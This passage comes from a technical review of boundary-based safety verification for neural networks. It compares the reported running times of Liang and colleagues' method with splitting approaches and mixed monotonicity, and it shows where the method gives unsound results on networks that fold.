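The published experiments fit this rough estimate fairly well. In the extended version, Liang and colleagues increased the number of slices one by one until the proof succeeded. For a neural ODE with two inputs, the boundary needed 4 slices per axis and the whole set needed 7, or 16 pieces compared with 49 cells. For an ordinary network with two inputs, the boundary needed 5 slices per axis and the whole set needed 8, or 20 pieces compared with 64 cells. For a network with three inputs, the boundary needed no splitting, so the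 proof used 6 facets, compared with 8 cells for the whole set. The running times in the next section also include the failed attempts with fewer slices.

The boundary method can do well even in higher dimensions when the proof narrowly succeeds on the unsplit boundary and narrowly fails on the unsplit whole set. This happened with the twelve-variable cart-and-pole model, where the proof failed on the whole set but succeeded on the 24 unsplit facets. Halving every axis of the whole set would have given 4,096 cells, but halving only one or two axes might have been enough. Liang and colleagues don't report trying this.

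### Comparison with selective splitting

These comparisons all divide the whole input set into equal cells, which wastes a lot of computation. Cells deep inside the set often have outputs well inside the safe set, so a coarse enclosure is enough for them. A verifier that splits only the cells that fail the safety check will leave the interior in large blocks and do most of its work near the boundary anyway.

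In the rotating square example, splitting only the cells or pieces that fail reduces the boundary method's advantage from a factor of 25 to less than 2. Let the safe set be $[-1.01, 1.01]^2$. With equal slices, the proof needs 10,000 cells for the whole square or 400 pieces for its boundary. Now suppose the verifier starts with the whole square and cuts every cell that fails into four. Cells that don't touch the square's edge pass immediately, and those that touch it pass after seven rounds of splitting. The verifier computes 1,925 enclosures, including the failed ones. If it starts with the four edges and halves every piece that fails, it computes 1,020.

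Modern verifiers do more than cut cells in half. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes one that uses the unsafe part of the output enclosure to work out which inputs could have produced it. The verifier removes all other inputs, encloses the outputs of the rest and repeats the process. In the paper's illustration, no unsafe part is left after four rounds. Like the boundary method, this technique removes large parts of the input set, but it doesn't require the network to be invertible. The two can be combined, because a facet of a zonotope is also a zonotope and a verifier could refine each facet in the same way. A fair test of the boundary method would compare running such a verifier on the whole input set with running it on only the facets.

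### Inputs the size of an image

The basic method helps little with images. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If every pixel can vary within an interval, the input set is a box with 1,568 facets, two per pixel. Each facet fixes one pixel and leaves 783 free, so enclosing its outputs is hardly easier than enclosing those of the whole box. In the squaring-neuron example, the band for a facet is 99.7% as high as the band for the whole set. If each enclosure takes one second on a single processor, the whole box takes one second and the facets take about 26 minutes.

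Splitting every axis doesn't help either. Cutting each one in two gives $2^{784}$ cells for the whole set and 784 times as many for the boundary. A verifier would do better to halve the interval of only the pixel that most influences the result, which gives two cells.

Letting only a few pixels vary doesn't help the method in its current form, because the input set then has fewer dimensions than the input space and therefore consists entirely of boundary points.

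The largest networks Liang and colleagues tested have 80 inputs and random weights. For these networks, the output intervals computed from the boundary were on average only 2% to 6% narrower than those computed from the whole input set, and the boundary of a box with 80 inputs has 160 facets to enclose.

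## Measured results on invertible networks

Liang and colleagues tested the boundary check on two neural ODEs and two networks of sigmoid neurons, treating all four as one-to-one on the input set. With two or three inputs, the check cut the running time by 34% to 92% compared with dividing the whole input set into equal cells. They did not test an invertible residual network in either of their two papers, although they name that architecture as a main application in both. They ran everything in MATLAB on one laptop processor.

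### The spiral

The two neural ODEs come from *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) by Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, who built an earlier verification tool for such models. One has two state variables, and its solutions trace a spiral. Its input set is the square $[1.5, 2.5] \times [-0.5, 0.5]$, and at time 6 the state must lie in $[-0.08, 0.9] \times [-1.5, -0.3]$.

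Liang and colleagues enclosed the outputs with zonotopes in CORA, a reachability toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, using time steps of 0.01. After each failed attempt, they added one slice per axis and started again:

| Slices per axis | Cells of the whole square | Time (s) | Pieces of the boundary | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.3 | 4 | 29.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 32.0 | 8 | 106.1 |
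| 3 | 9 | 111.7 | 12 | 159.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 235.0 | 16 | 220.8 (safe) |
| 5 | 25 | 325.3 | – | – |
| 6 | 36 | 477.5 | – | – |
| 7 | 49 | 671.3 (safe) | – | – |
| All rounds | 140 | 1,856.1 | 40 | 516.4 |

Without splitting, checking the boundary took 8.9 times as long as checking the whole square. It became as fast at four slices, the break-even point expected from the piece count for two inputs.

With three or more slices, each enclosure took between 12 and 15 seconds, whether it covered a cell or a piece of an edge. The time saved therefore comes almost entirely from computing fewer enclosures. The single enclosure of the whole square took only 3.3 seconds. Perhaps it grew so large that the computation stopped early, but Liang and colleagues don't explain it. If it had taken 13 seconds like the others, checking the boundary in that round would have taken only about twice as long as enclosing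 the whole square.

Liang and colleagues report a time saving on this test of 67.1% in the original paper and 72.2% in the extended version, from the same measurements. The first figure is based on only the two successful rounds, which took 220.8 and 671.3 seconds, while the second is based on total times, including the failed rounds. The lower figure is the saving for a user who knows in advance how many slices each method needs.

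A user who doesn't know how many slices are needed could double the number after each failure instead of adding one. At the measured speeds, this would take about 1,150 seconds for the whole square, if eight slices are enough for it, and 357 seconds for its boundary. Checking only the boundary would save about 69% of the time, so the saving hardly depends on how the user searches for the number of slices.

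The boundary method's speed advantage depends on giving every cell the same size. The method's total of 516 seconds is enough time for about 38 enclosures at 13.7 seconds each. A verifier that started with the whole square and split only the cells that failed would be faster if it needed fewer than that. But the boundary method would also gain from selective splitting, and Liang and colleagues don't report how many cells or pieces failed in each round, so we can't tell which method would be faster.

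### The cart and pole

The other neural ODE is the twelve-variable cart-and-pole model. Each variable starts within 0.001 of zero, and the model runs to time 1.1. Checking the 24 facets of the input set without splitting them was enough to verify safety, but checking the whole set without splitting it was not. Enclosing the outputs of the facets took about 7,400 seconds.

No successful run on the whole set is available for comparison. Each facet took 308 seconds on average. If a cell of the whole set takes about as long, a verifier could make one failed attempt on the unsplit set and then enclose 23 cells in the same two hours. Halving four of the twelve axes would produce only 16 cells. The experiment shows that the boundary gave a tighter enclosure than the unsplit whole set, but it doesn't show that using the boundary proves safety faster than splitting does.

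### Two sigmoid networks

The remaining two networks are fully connected, with sigmoid neurons. In the extended version, one has two inputs, two outputs and five hidden layers of ten neurons. Liang and colleagues enclosed its outputs with polynomial zonotopes for four square input sets centred at the origin, with sides from 0.75 to 0.9. Using the boundary, they proved safety for all four without splitting it. Using the whole set without splitting it, they could do so only for the smallest.

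They then enlarged the square to $[-1, 1]^2$ and widened the safe set. The proof needed 20 pieces of the boundary or 64 cells of the whole square. Over all rounds, checking the boundary took 85.8 seconds and checking the whole square took 306.1 seconds. The boundary check took 72% less time, almost the same reduction as on the spiral.

The other network has three inputs, three outputs and five hidden layers of five neurons. The six unsplit facets of the input cube were enough, whereas the whole cube had to be cut into eight cells:

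| Side of the cube | Whole set, both rounds (s) | Boundary (s) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.43 | 4.11 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 6.52 | 4.25 | 35% |
| 1.00 | 6.66 | 4.37 | 34% |

A verifier that slices every axis equally must go from one cell to at least eight, but it could instead halve just one axis. At about 0.7 seconds per cell, this would take 2.2 seconds including the failed first attempt, roughly half as long as checking the boundary. Halving two axes right after the failed attempt would take about 3.6 seconds in total. Liang and colleagues don't say whether either split would have been enough.

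The original paper reports the largest time saving, on its two-input network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons. (Both papers call their two-input network $N_3$, so the results are easy to confuse.) Liang and colleagues used DeepZ, a fast tool based on ordinary zonotopes. Checking the boundary took 0.0624 seconds with 20 pieces, while checking the whole set took 0.7405 seconds with 64 cells, a saving of 91.6%.

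Checking the whole input set took 12 times as long as checking the boundary but used only 3.2 times as many enclosures. The rest of the gap comes from the time per enclosure, which was about 12 milliseconds for a cell and 3 for a boundary piece. A cell starts with two generators and a boundary piece with one, but this should hardly matter once the zonotope has gained error terms from hundreds of neurons. Start-up time or random variation probably accounts for much of the difference in time per enclosure, since the whole experiment took less than a second and the paper gives one timing for each method.

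### Nearly constant outputs

In the extended version, the safe set for the smaller squares measures 0.00028 by 0.00016. Since the proofs succeeded, the two-input network must map a square of side 0.9 into that rectangle, so its outputs span a range more than 3,000 times narrower than its inputs. For the three-input network, the factor is more than 33,000. A controller or classifier that barely reacted to its inputs would be of little use, and neither paper mentions a task the networks were trained for. The safe sets don't correspond to any practical requirement either. Liang and colleagues appear to have fitted them closely around the outputs so that a slightly looser enclosure would fail.

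Such strong shrinking also makes it hard to prove that the network is invertible. If a network is one-to-one, the volume of its reachable set equals the volume of the input set times the average absolute value of the Jacobian determinant. For the three-input network on the cube of side 1, this average is at most $2 \times 10^{-14}$. An interval calculation through five hidden layers must be accurate enough to distinguish numbers that small from zero.

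Liang and colleagues state that the determinants are non-zero, but their comparison leaves out the time needed to check this. For a non-invertible network in the same paper, the check took about 10 of 36 seconds. A check of that length would hardly affect the result for the two-input network, where analyzing only the boundary saved 220 seconds. For the three-input network, it would take several times longer than the 2.3 seconds saved. Neural ODEs and invertible residual networks don't need the check, so a test on residual networks would have been a fairer measure of what the method can do.

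### Mixed monotonicity

A second research group has since tested the boundary method with mixed monotonicity, a different way of enclosing outputs. It builds on the fact that if a function increases with every input, its smallest and largest values on a box are at two opposite corners. Evaluating the function at those two corners therefore gives its exact range.

A mixed-monotone function can increase with some inputs and decrease with others. For example, $u - v$ on the unit square is smallest at $u = 0$, $v = 1$ and largest at $u = 1$, $v = 0$. We can bound such a function from below by evaluating it at the lower limit of each input that raises it and the upper limit of each input that lowers it.

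For a differential equation $dx/dt = f(x)$, we can let the limits themselves evolve. Let $a$ be the vector of lower limits and $b$ the vector of upper limits, and solve

$$\frac{da}{dt} = g(a, b), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = g(b, a).$$

The function $g$ must satisfy $g(x, x) = f(x)$. Its $i$-th component must not increase with any coordinate of the second argument, and must not decrease with any coordinate of the first argument except possibly the $i$-th. The $i$-th is exempt because a solution can cross the lower limit $a_i$ only when its own $i$-th coordinate equals $a_i$. If these conditions hold, every solution that starts between $a$ and $b$ stays between them.

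To construct $g$, we only need bounds on the Jacobian of $f$. Where a slope changes sign, adding and subtracting a steep enough linear term splits the function into an increasing part and a decreasing part. *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) had already applied this idea to ordinary feedforward networks with any Lipschitz-continuous activation function.

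The method solves one equation with twice as many variables, which is fast. But the result is always a box, so it suffers from the wrapping effect. Take the rotation $dx/dt = -y$, $dy/dt = x$ and a square of side 1 centred at the origin. The lower limit of $x$ falls at a rate equal to the upper limit of $y$, and the upper limit of $x$ falls at a rate equal to the lower limit of $y$. The width of the box in $x$ therefore grows at a rate equal to its width in $y$, and vice versa, so both widths equal $e^t$. At time 1, the possible enclosures compare as follows:

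| Method | Enclosures computed | Width of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 1 | 2.72 |
| Four edges | 4 | 2.38 |
| Four quarter squares | 4 | 2.05 |
| Smallest possible box | – | 1.38 |

Enclosing the four edges separately gives a tighter result than enclosing the whole square, because each edge starts with no width in one direction. Cutting the square into quarters also takes four enclosures and gives an even tighter result.

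### The test by Sayed and colleagues

Sayed and colleagues released their study of mixed monotonicity for neural ODEs in October 2025 and published it in workshop proceedings in 2026. They implemented the method in TIRA, an interval toolbox, and tried three variants. The single-step variant solves the equation for the limits once, over the whole time span. The incremental variant stops at intermediate times and restarts from the box it has reached. The boundary variant runs the single-step calculation on each facet of the input box.

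The comparison included CORA on the whole input set, CORA on its boundary, and NNV 2.0 on the whole set. NNV uses star sets, which are like zonotopes whose coefficients must also satisfy linear constraints.

One test model is a two-dimensional spiral, run to time 1. The other is an attractor with five state variables, $dx/dt = \tau x + W \tanh x$ with $\tau = -10^{-6}$, run to time 2. Sayed and colleagues report these times in seconds and these sizes for the enclosures:

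| Method | Spiral: time | Spiral: size | Attractor: time | Attractor: sizes in three planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, whole set | 19.64 | 1.61 | 13.22 | 1.33, 1.11, 1.13 |
| CORA, boundary | 70.83 | 1.15 | 109.1 | 1.18, 0.99, 1.08 |
| NNV 2.0, whole set | 17.25 | 1.71 | 11.98 | 2.52, 8.74, 2.43 |
| TIRA, single-step | 0.66 | 24.59 | 0.83 | 2.29, 2.30, 1.79 |
| TIRA, incremental | 63.13 | 24.59 | 25.41 | 2.29, 2.30, 1.79 |
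| TIRA, boundary | 2.84 | 12.05 | 7.06 | 2.29, 2.30, 1.79 |

The paper's poster labels the sizes "tightness" and gives no unit, but smaller values are better. The values look like areas relative to some reference region. One value is 0.99, so they can't be comparing a complete enclosure with the exact reachable set, because a complete enclosure is never smaller than the set it contains. The reference may be a larger region, such as a box around sampled outputs, or the calculation may leave out the hollow middle surrounded by the enclosures of the facets.

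With CORA, analyzing only the boundary gave the tightest enclosures in the test. On the spiral, the enclosure was 29% smaller than the one from the whole set, but the analysis took 3.6 times as long. On the attractor, whose input set has ten facets, the enclosures were 4% to 11% smaller and the analysis took 8.3 times as long. The boundary analysis was also much slower in the unsplit round of Liang and colleagues' spiral test.

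With mixed monotonicity, analyzing only the boundary of the input set halved the size of the estimated reachable set on the spiral, but took 4.3 times as long as analyzing the whole set. On the attractor, it took 8.5 times as long and left the size unchanged. One possible reason is that the box computed from the whole input set was already the smallest one that contains the reachable set. By the maximum principle, the outputs of the boundary touch every side of that smallest box, so analyzing only the boundary can't shrink it.

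The incremental variant gave the same sizes as the single-step variant but took about 96 times as much computation on the spiral. We should expect the sizes to match if $g$ stays the same throughout. The equation for the limits depends only on the two corners of the box, so restarting from the box continues the old solution. In the rotation example, stopping halfway multiplies the width by $e^{0.5}$ twice, which again gives $e$.

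Sayed and colleagues also tried a version that uses bounds on how the final state depends on the initial state. For that version, checking only the boundary did not change the size on either model, although sizes on the attractor reached 40.67.

On the attractor, TIRA's single-step mixed monotonicity method is reported to be 131 times faster than CORA, but that figure compares it with CORA's boundary run. When both tools enclose the whole set, it is 16 times faster. For the spiral, the reported factor is 25, which fits the two boundary runs, while the whole-set times differ by a factor of 30. The faster method is much less precise on the spiral, where its enclosure is 15 times the size of CORA's.

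In their published abstract, they recommend the approach for high-dimensional and real-time applications, but they tested it with at most five state variables. They also didn't split any input set or try to prove a safety property, so they didn't test the case in which the boundary method is supposed to save time. They list splitting as future work, and Sayed has described a planned verifier that would choose which input intervals to split and search for counterexamples.

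### Networks that need only two evaluations

Mixed monotonicity can also be built into a network, just as invertibility can. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, construct a network as the difference of two subnetworks,

$$N(x) = P(x) - Q(x),$$

both of which have only non-negative weights and increasing activation functions. Neither $P$ nor $Q$ can then decrease when an input increases. If $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper corners of the input box, the outputs must lie between $P(l) - Q(u)$ and $P(u) - Q(l)$. Computing both limits takes two ordinary forward passes, however many inputs the network has. The boundary method would have to enclose the outputs of $2n$ facets.

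The network in this design doesn't need to be invertible or have as many outputs as inputs. One of the paper's examples is $1 - |x - 1|$ on $[0, 2]$, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. No invertible network can represent this function, but it is easy to write as a difference of two increasing functions.

The tightness of the enclosure depends on the two functions chosen. The enclosure is $[-2, 2]$ with $P(x) = x$ and $Q(x) = 2\max(x-1, 0)$, and $[-1, 1]$ with $P(x) = \min(x, 1)$ and $Q(x) = \max(x-1, 0)$. The true range is $[0, 1]$. Fingerhut and colleagues therefore penalize the size of the enclosure during training.

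The enclosure provably can't be smaller than the function's total variation, which for a function of one variable is the sum of all its rises and falls. In the example, this is 2, so $[-1, 1]$ is the smallest possible enclosure of this kind, although it is twice as wide as the true range. Training brought the size to within 0.5% of the lower bound. On deep networks, the enclosures were on average 5.1% larger than those from α-CROWN, a widely used method that optimises linear bounds, but were orders of magnitude faster to compute.

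Fingerhut and colleagues say that this doesn't sacrifice accuracy, but average accuracy was slightly lower than an ordinary network's in six of their seven comparisons. For a three-layer network that predicts the motion of a pendulum, the $R^2$ score fell from 0.994 to 0.988. Most of the differences are comparable to the variation between training runs.

### Comparison with current verifiers

The tests above compare checking the boundary with checking either equal slices of the whole set or a single enclosure of it. Leading verifiers search more selectively. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools on 16 regular and 9 additional sets of problems. The top five were, in order, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA and NNV.

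Most of these tools use branch and bound. They split a problem into cases, discard the cases they can prove safe and continue with the rest. α,β-CROWN can split either the input set or the range of a neuron. In 2025, its developers added a technique that cuts away parts of the input set where no violation is possible. They report that it reduced the problem size and the running time by more than half on one group of problems about the stability of controllers. Like the refinement technique in the previous section, this one doesn't require an invertible network.

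PyRAT uses heuristics to decide which input to split, so it wouldn't have to cut a cube into eight cells if two were enough. CORA, which Liang and colleagues used for the spiral, has a competition version that also splits inputs and neurons and processes many cases at once on a graphics card. NNV first looks for a counterexample among sampled inputs, which the basic boundary algorithm doesn't do.

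None of the six best-placed teams mentions restricting the computation to the boundary when describing its tool. The basic form of this method wouldn't work on many of the competition's problems. Image classifiers, for example, have far more inputs than outputs, so they can't be one-to-one.

The ACAS Xu networks, also part of the competition, would be a more natural test case because they have five inputs and five outputs. But they use ReLU neurons, so the determinant test doesn't apply. Each network has 300 hidden neurons, so Cui and colleagues' collision search would need 610 binary variables, compared with 132 for their Van der Pol network.

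## Where the method fails for non-invertible networks, and a partial repair

The network $N(x) = \tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1)$ has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Let the input set be $[-3, 3]$ and the safe set $[0, 0.1]$. The boundary of the input set consists of −3 and 3, which both have the output 0.035, so the verifier returns "Safe". But the input 0 has the output 1.52, and every input between −2.46 and 2.46, which is 82% of the input set, has an unsafe output.

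A verifier that propagates the whole interval can't make this mistake. Interval arithmetic encloses the outputs in $[-1.93, 2.00]$, which is loose but correct, and the verifier returns "Unknown". Under the competition rules described in the first section, one false "Safe" cancels the points from fifteen correct proofs.

### Folding

The slope of $N$ is positive to the left of 0 and negative to the right, so the network folds the interval at 0 and lays one half on top of the other. The input 0 lies in the interior of the input set, but its output is the upper end of the reachable set.

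The fold comes from the output layer. The hidden layer maps the interval one-to-one onto a curve in the plane, with points $(\tanh(x+1), \tanh(x-1))$. The output layer then subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which amounts to projecting the curve onto a line. As $x$ increases, the projected point moves along this line in one direction and then back.

Folding is also common in trained networks. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, ran more than 10,000 experiments to track how the shape of a data set changes from layer to layer. A well-trained classifier nearly always turned each of two classes into a single piece without holes, however tangled the classes were at the input. One ReLU network with three neurons per layer learned to separate five discs from the rest of a square, and its layers visibly folded the square to bring the discs together.

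According to Naitzat and colleagues, tanh networks are homeomorphisms and change the topology of the data only through rounding errors. This holds for tanh applied to each coordinate, but not for every network built from it. The two-neuron network above folds even in exact arithmetic, because its output layer is narrower than its hidden layer.

Most ordinary neural networks are non-invertible. *BernBRS* (2026), which works backwards from a set of outputs to the inputs that cause them, calls neural networks "inherently non-invertible", but the architectures described earlier are exceptions. The boundary check can still work when a network sends several inputs to one output, as with the angle-doubling map. It fails when an interior input lands on the edge of the reachable set, which can happen when the network folds the input set or when a ReLU layer collapses a whole region to a single point.

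### A fold in two dimensions

Liang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network from Xiang and Johnson (2018), *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*. The network has two inputs, seven tanh neurons and two outputs, its weights are random, and the input set is $[-1,1]^2$. Their plot shows that part of the reachable set's boundary does not come from the boundary of the square.

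The published weights confirm this. The Jacobian determinant is about −0.52 at the input (0, 0) and 0.16 at (1, 1), and this change of sign means the network can't be one-to-one on the square.

Liang and colleagues don't give a safe set for this example, but it is easy to find one that leads to a false proof. Suppose the outputs must satisfy

$$y_1 + 4y_2 \ge -2.$$

Numerical evaluation along the four edges of the square gives a minimum of about −1.92 for $y_1 + 4y_2$, near the input (−1, 0.46), so all the boundary inputs are safe. But the interior input (0, 0.2) has the output (−0.583, −0.374), for which $y_1 + 4y_2$ is about −2.08, so it is unsafe. The maximum principle fails because the network is not an open map. The shape of the safe set does not cause the failure, since the set is a half-plane and therefore convex.

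### When every point is a boundary point

Even when a network is one-to-one, the method may be unable to discard any inputs. If the network has more outputs than inputs, its reachable set has no interior, like the semicircle discussed earlier, so any input may matter to the safety check.

Augmented neural ODEs are the main example. Dupont and colleagues append $p$ zeros to the $d$ coordinates of each input and solve the differential equation in $d + p$ dimensions. The flow can then use the extra dimensions to move points around each other instead of squeezing them past.

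With $d = p = 1$, an augmented neural ODE can reproduce the folding network exactly. Let $h$ be the original coordinate and $a$ the added one, and take

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = 0, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \tanh(h+1) - \tanh(h-1).$$

Since $h$ never changes, $a$ grows at a constant rate. The flow takes $(x, 0)$ to $(x, N(x))$ at time 1, and a final linear layer can extract the second coordinate. No plain neural ODE on a line can do this, because its output always increases with its input.

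This flow is a homeomorphism of the plane, as expected from the theory, but propagating only −3 and 3 gives the same false proof as before. The flow's input set is the segment from (−3, 0) to (3, 0), and every point of this segment is a boundary point in the plane, as with the flat square discussed earlier. The method is therefore sound only if we propagate the whole segment.

Thickening the input set doesn't help either. Letting each added coordinate vary between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ gives the set an interior, but the resulting box has two facets for each added coordinate, and each contains a complete copy of $X$. The verifier would therefore have more to propagate than if it used $X$ itself.

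The models affected are the ones that users have reason to prefer. Dupont and colleagues compared plain and augmented neural ODEs with the same number of parameters on three image collections:

| Test accuracy | Plain | Augmented |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.7% | 60.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 81.0% | 83.5% |

In another test on MNIST, adding ten channels of zeros let the model reach the same loss in about a tenth of the training iterations. The model then has 8,624 dimensions, but its input set has at most 784.

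A widening hidden layer is not always a problem. The small tanh network from the first section goes from two dimensions to five and back to two, and it is a homeomorphism on the unit square. The method depends only on the map from the network's inputs to its final outputs, provided the verifier treats the network as a single map and doesn't restart the boundary computation at the wide layer.

A network may also have fewer final outputs than inputs. In *General Inner Approximation of Vector-valued Functions*, Mullier, Goubault and colleagues (2013) prove that the boundary of the image still comes from the boundary of the input set if the Jacobian meets a full-rank condition. For $m$ outputs, there must be a choice of $m$ inputs whose $m \times m$ block of the Jacobian has a non-zero determinant throughout the input set. An augmented neural ODE with a narrow linear layer at the end could pass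 this test. The augmented neural ODE above correctly fails it because the slope of $N$ is zero at 0.

### Discarding only the well-behaved part

For networks that fold, Liang and colleagues propose a second algorithm, which propagates more than the boundary but less than the whole input set:

1. Find a region $A$ inside $X$ that does not touch the boundary of $X$ and on which the network is a homeomorphism.
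2. Discard $A$ and enclose the outputs of the rest of $X$, including the edge of $A$.
3. If the enclosure lies in $S$, return "Safe". Otherwise return "Unknown".

The proof applies the boundary check to $A$. The part that the verifier propagates contains the boundary of $A$, so the outputs from that boundary are safe. Since the network is a homeomorphism on $A$, the inputs inside $A$ must also have safe outputs.

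In the one-dimensional example, we can discard everything except −3, 3 and the middle piece $[-0.1, 0.1]$. Interval arithmetic encloses the outputs of the middle piece in $[1.43, 1.60]$, so the method no longer falsely proves safety for the safe set $[0, 0.1]$. If the safe set is $[0, 2]$, checking the three pieces proves safety, whereas enclosing the outputs of the whole interval at once does not.

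But the published theorem doesn't quite cover this example, because the network isn't one-to-one on the whole discarded region. That region consists of two intervals, one on each side of the fold. The network is one-to-one on each interval, but $N(-x) = N(x)$. The same gap can arise whenever a verifier tests cells separately and discards their union, which is how Liang and colleagues find $A$. Applying the theorem to one cell at a time would avoid the gap, but then the verifier would have to propagate the edges of every discarded cell.

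Openness closes the gap without this extra work:

> Let $A$ be an open subset of the interior of $X$, and let $N$ be an open map on $A$. If $N(X \setminus A) \subseteq S$ and every connected component of the complement of $S$ is unbounded, then $N(X) \subseteq S$.

The proof of the original soundness theorem carries over with $X \setminus A$ in place of the boundary, and changes only in the step showing that the outputs in an unsafe piece $C$ form an open subset of $C$. Any output in $C$ comes from an input $x$ in $A$, since all other inputs have safe outputs. Because $N$ is open on $A$, a small ball around $N(x)$ consists entirely of outputs.

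A verifier can therefore take $A$ to be the interior of the union of all cells that pass the Jacobian test. The determinant is also non-zero on the edges between these cells, so the network is open there and the verifier doesn't need to propagate those edges. This holds even if two distant cells have outputs in common.

If $A$ is the whole interior of $X$, the theorem reduces to the original boundary check. For a network that folds, the largest region the test could discard is the set of all interior points where the determinant is non-zero. The verifier would then need to propagate only the boundary and the singular points, the same two sets that appear in the lemma by Goldsztejn and Jaulin. In the one-dimensional example, these points are −3, 0 and 3, and their outputs give the exact range.

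The theorem also narrows the search for counterexamples. If any input in $X$ has an unsafe output, then some input outside $A$ does too, so the search can skip $A$. Liang and colleagues suggest using their version this way.

### Cells saved in the seven-neuron network

Liang and colleagues divided the square $[-1,1]^2$ into 40,000 equal cells, 200 along each axis, and tested each one:

| | Cells |
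|---|---|
| Pass the test | 31,473 |
| Fail the test | 8,527 |
| Pass but touch the boundary of the square | 544 |
| Left to propagate | 9,071 |

The verifier has to enclose the outputs of 23% of the cells. Most of these are probably included only because the test is coarse. In two dimensions, the points where the determinant is zero usually form curves. A curve that crosses the grid without turning back in either coordinate passes through at most about 400 cells, far fewer than 8,527.

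Only the outer edges of the 544 boundary cells need to be propagated, because $A$ can extend up to the boundary of the square as long as it excludes the boundary itself. This doesn't reduce the number of pieces, but an edge gives a tighter enclosure than a cell.

The repair computes fewer enclosures but doesn't necessarily take less work, because it must first test all 40,000 cells. For such a small network, testing a cell takes more work than enclosing its outputs. Interval arithmetic needs 28 multiplications to enclose a cell's outputs, one for each weight. Bounding the determinant takes about 44, because the verifier must enclose the inputs of the hidden neurons, then combine the neurons' slopes into four Jacobian entries and multiply those. By this count, the repair takes about 1.7 times as much work as enclosing all the cells. Liang and colleagues give no running times for this example.

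### Two measurements on a network called $N_5$

They do give times for a network that they call $N_5$, although the name refers to different networks in their two papers.

In the original paper, Liang and colleagues used a network with ten hidden layers of 100 sigmoid neurons and the input set $[-0.5, 0.5]^2$. Their algorithm took 0.0459 seconds, compared with 0.0522 seconds for the whole set split into four equal parts. They don't say whether this saving of about 0.006 seconds, or 12%, accounts for the time spent on the test.

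The paper also mixes up the two parts of the input set. The algorithm discards $A = [-0.45, 0.3]^2$ and propagates the frame around it, which covers 43.75% of the input set. The paper instead presents $A$ as the small region extracted for verification, covering "only 56.25%" of the input set.

The extended version gives a more informative measurement. There, Liang and colleagues use a network with three hidden layers and the input set $[-9.5, -9] \times [9.25, 9.5]$, and they enclose the outputs with polynomial zonotopes:

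| | Whole set | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cells propagated | 50 | 27 |
| Testing (s) | – | 10.4 |
| Propagation (s) | 47.3 | 25.2 |
| Total (s) | 47.3 | 35.6 |

The repair saved 25% of the time, with the test eliminating 23 of the 50 cells. Each enclosure took a little over 0.9 seconds with either method, so the test had to eliminate at least 11 cells to make up for the time it took to run.

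The coordinates of $A$ fit a grid of 10 by 5 cells. In such a grid, 26 cells touch the boundary of the input set, and the algorithm kept these whether or not they passed the test. It discarded all but one of the other 24. That one cell may have failed only because the interval calculation was coarse, and the network could even be one-to-one on the whole input set. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about networks that fold.

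### When the test is worth its cost

Suppose testing a cell takes time $\tau$ and enclosing its outputs takes time $p$. If the test eliminates a fraction $q$ of the cells, the repair saves time only when

$$q > \frac{\tau}{p}.$$

In the experiment with polynomial zonotopes, $\tau/p$ was about 0.22 and $q$ was 0.46. With plain interval arithmetic on the seven-neuron network, $\tau/p$ is about 1.6 by the count above. The repair can't save time there, since $q$ can't exceed 1. It is most useful when the enclosures are slow to compute and the test is fast.

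Discarding a cell also saves more work if the cell would otherwise need a lot of splitting. If a cell would have to be cut into 16 parts before its enclosures fit inside the safe set, one successful test on the undivided cell saves computing 16 enclosures. But larger cells are more likely to fail the test.

Liang and colleagues test the cells first and then enclose the outputs of those that remain. A verifier could instead compute the enclosures first and test only the cells whose enclosures extend outside the safe set. If such a cell passes, the verifier discards it instead of splitting it, and propagates any edges the cell shares with the boundary of $X$. The theorem above still applies, because every input outside the discarded region has a proven safe output. This order, which neither paper tries, would avoid testing cells that a single enclosure proves safe.

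The rule that $A$ must not include cells touching the boundary seriously limits the method in higher dimensions. With ten slices per axis, 36% of the cells touch the boundary in two dimensions, 67% in five and 93% in twelve. An algorithm that keeps all these cells could therefore discard at most 7% of a twelve-dimensional input set. Keeping only their outer facets avoids this problem, but the number of facet pieces then grows as described in the section on the boundary computation.

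The repair can also work for ReLU networks. On a cell where no neuron switches between zero and its linear part, the network is a linear map plus a constant. If the map's matrix is invertible, the network is open on that cell and the verifier can discard it. The verifier must keep cells in which a neuron switches, unless another argument rules out a fold. The more neurons a network has, the smaller the cells must usually be for many of them to contain no switches.

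## Networks whose layers never widen

Most classifiers can't be one-to-one because they have far more inputs than outputs. In their extended version, Liang and colleagues therefore replace invertibility with openness, which is enough for the soundness theorem to hold. They show that a network is open if its layers never get wider and its weights and activation functions meet two simple conditions.

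### The open-map theorem

A network is an open map if no layer has more neurons than the one before it, every weight matrix has full rank, and every activation function is continuous and strictly increasing.

The whole network sends open sets to open sets if each step of its computation does.

- **The linear part.** Let $W$ have no more rows than columns. Full rank then means that no row is a combination of the others. To change the output $Wx$ by a small vector $d$, add $W^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}d$ to the input. The length of this addition is at most $|d|/s$, where $s > 0$ is the smallest singular value of $W$. A ball of radius $r$ around $x$ therefore covers a ball of radius $sr$ around the output.
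- **The activation function.** A continuous, strictly increasing function sends open intervals to open intervals. Applied to each coordinate, it sends a small open box around a point to another open box.

Sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU all meet the condition on activation functions. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small positive slope instead of replacing them with zero, as ReLU does.

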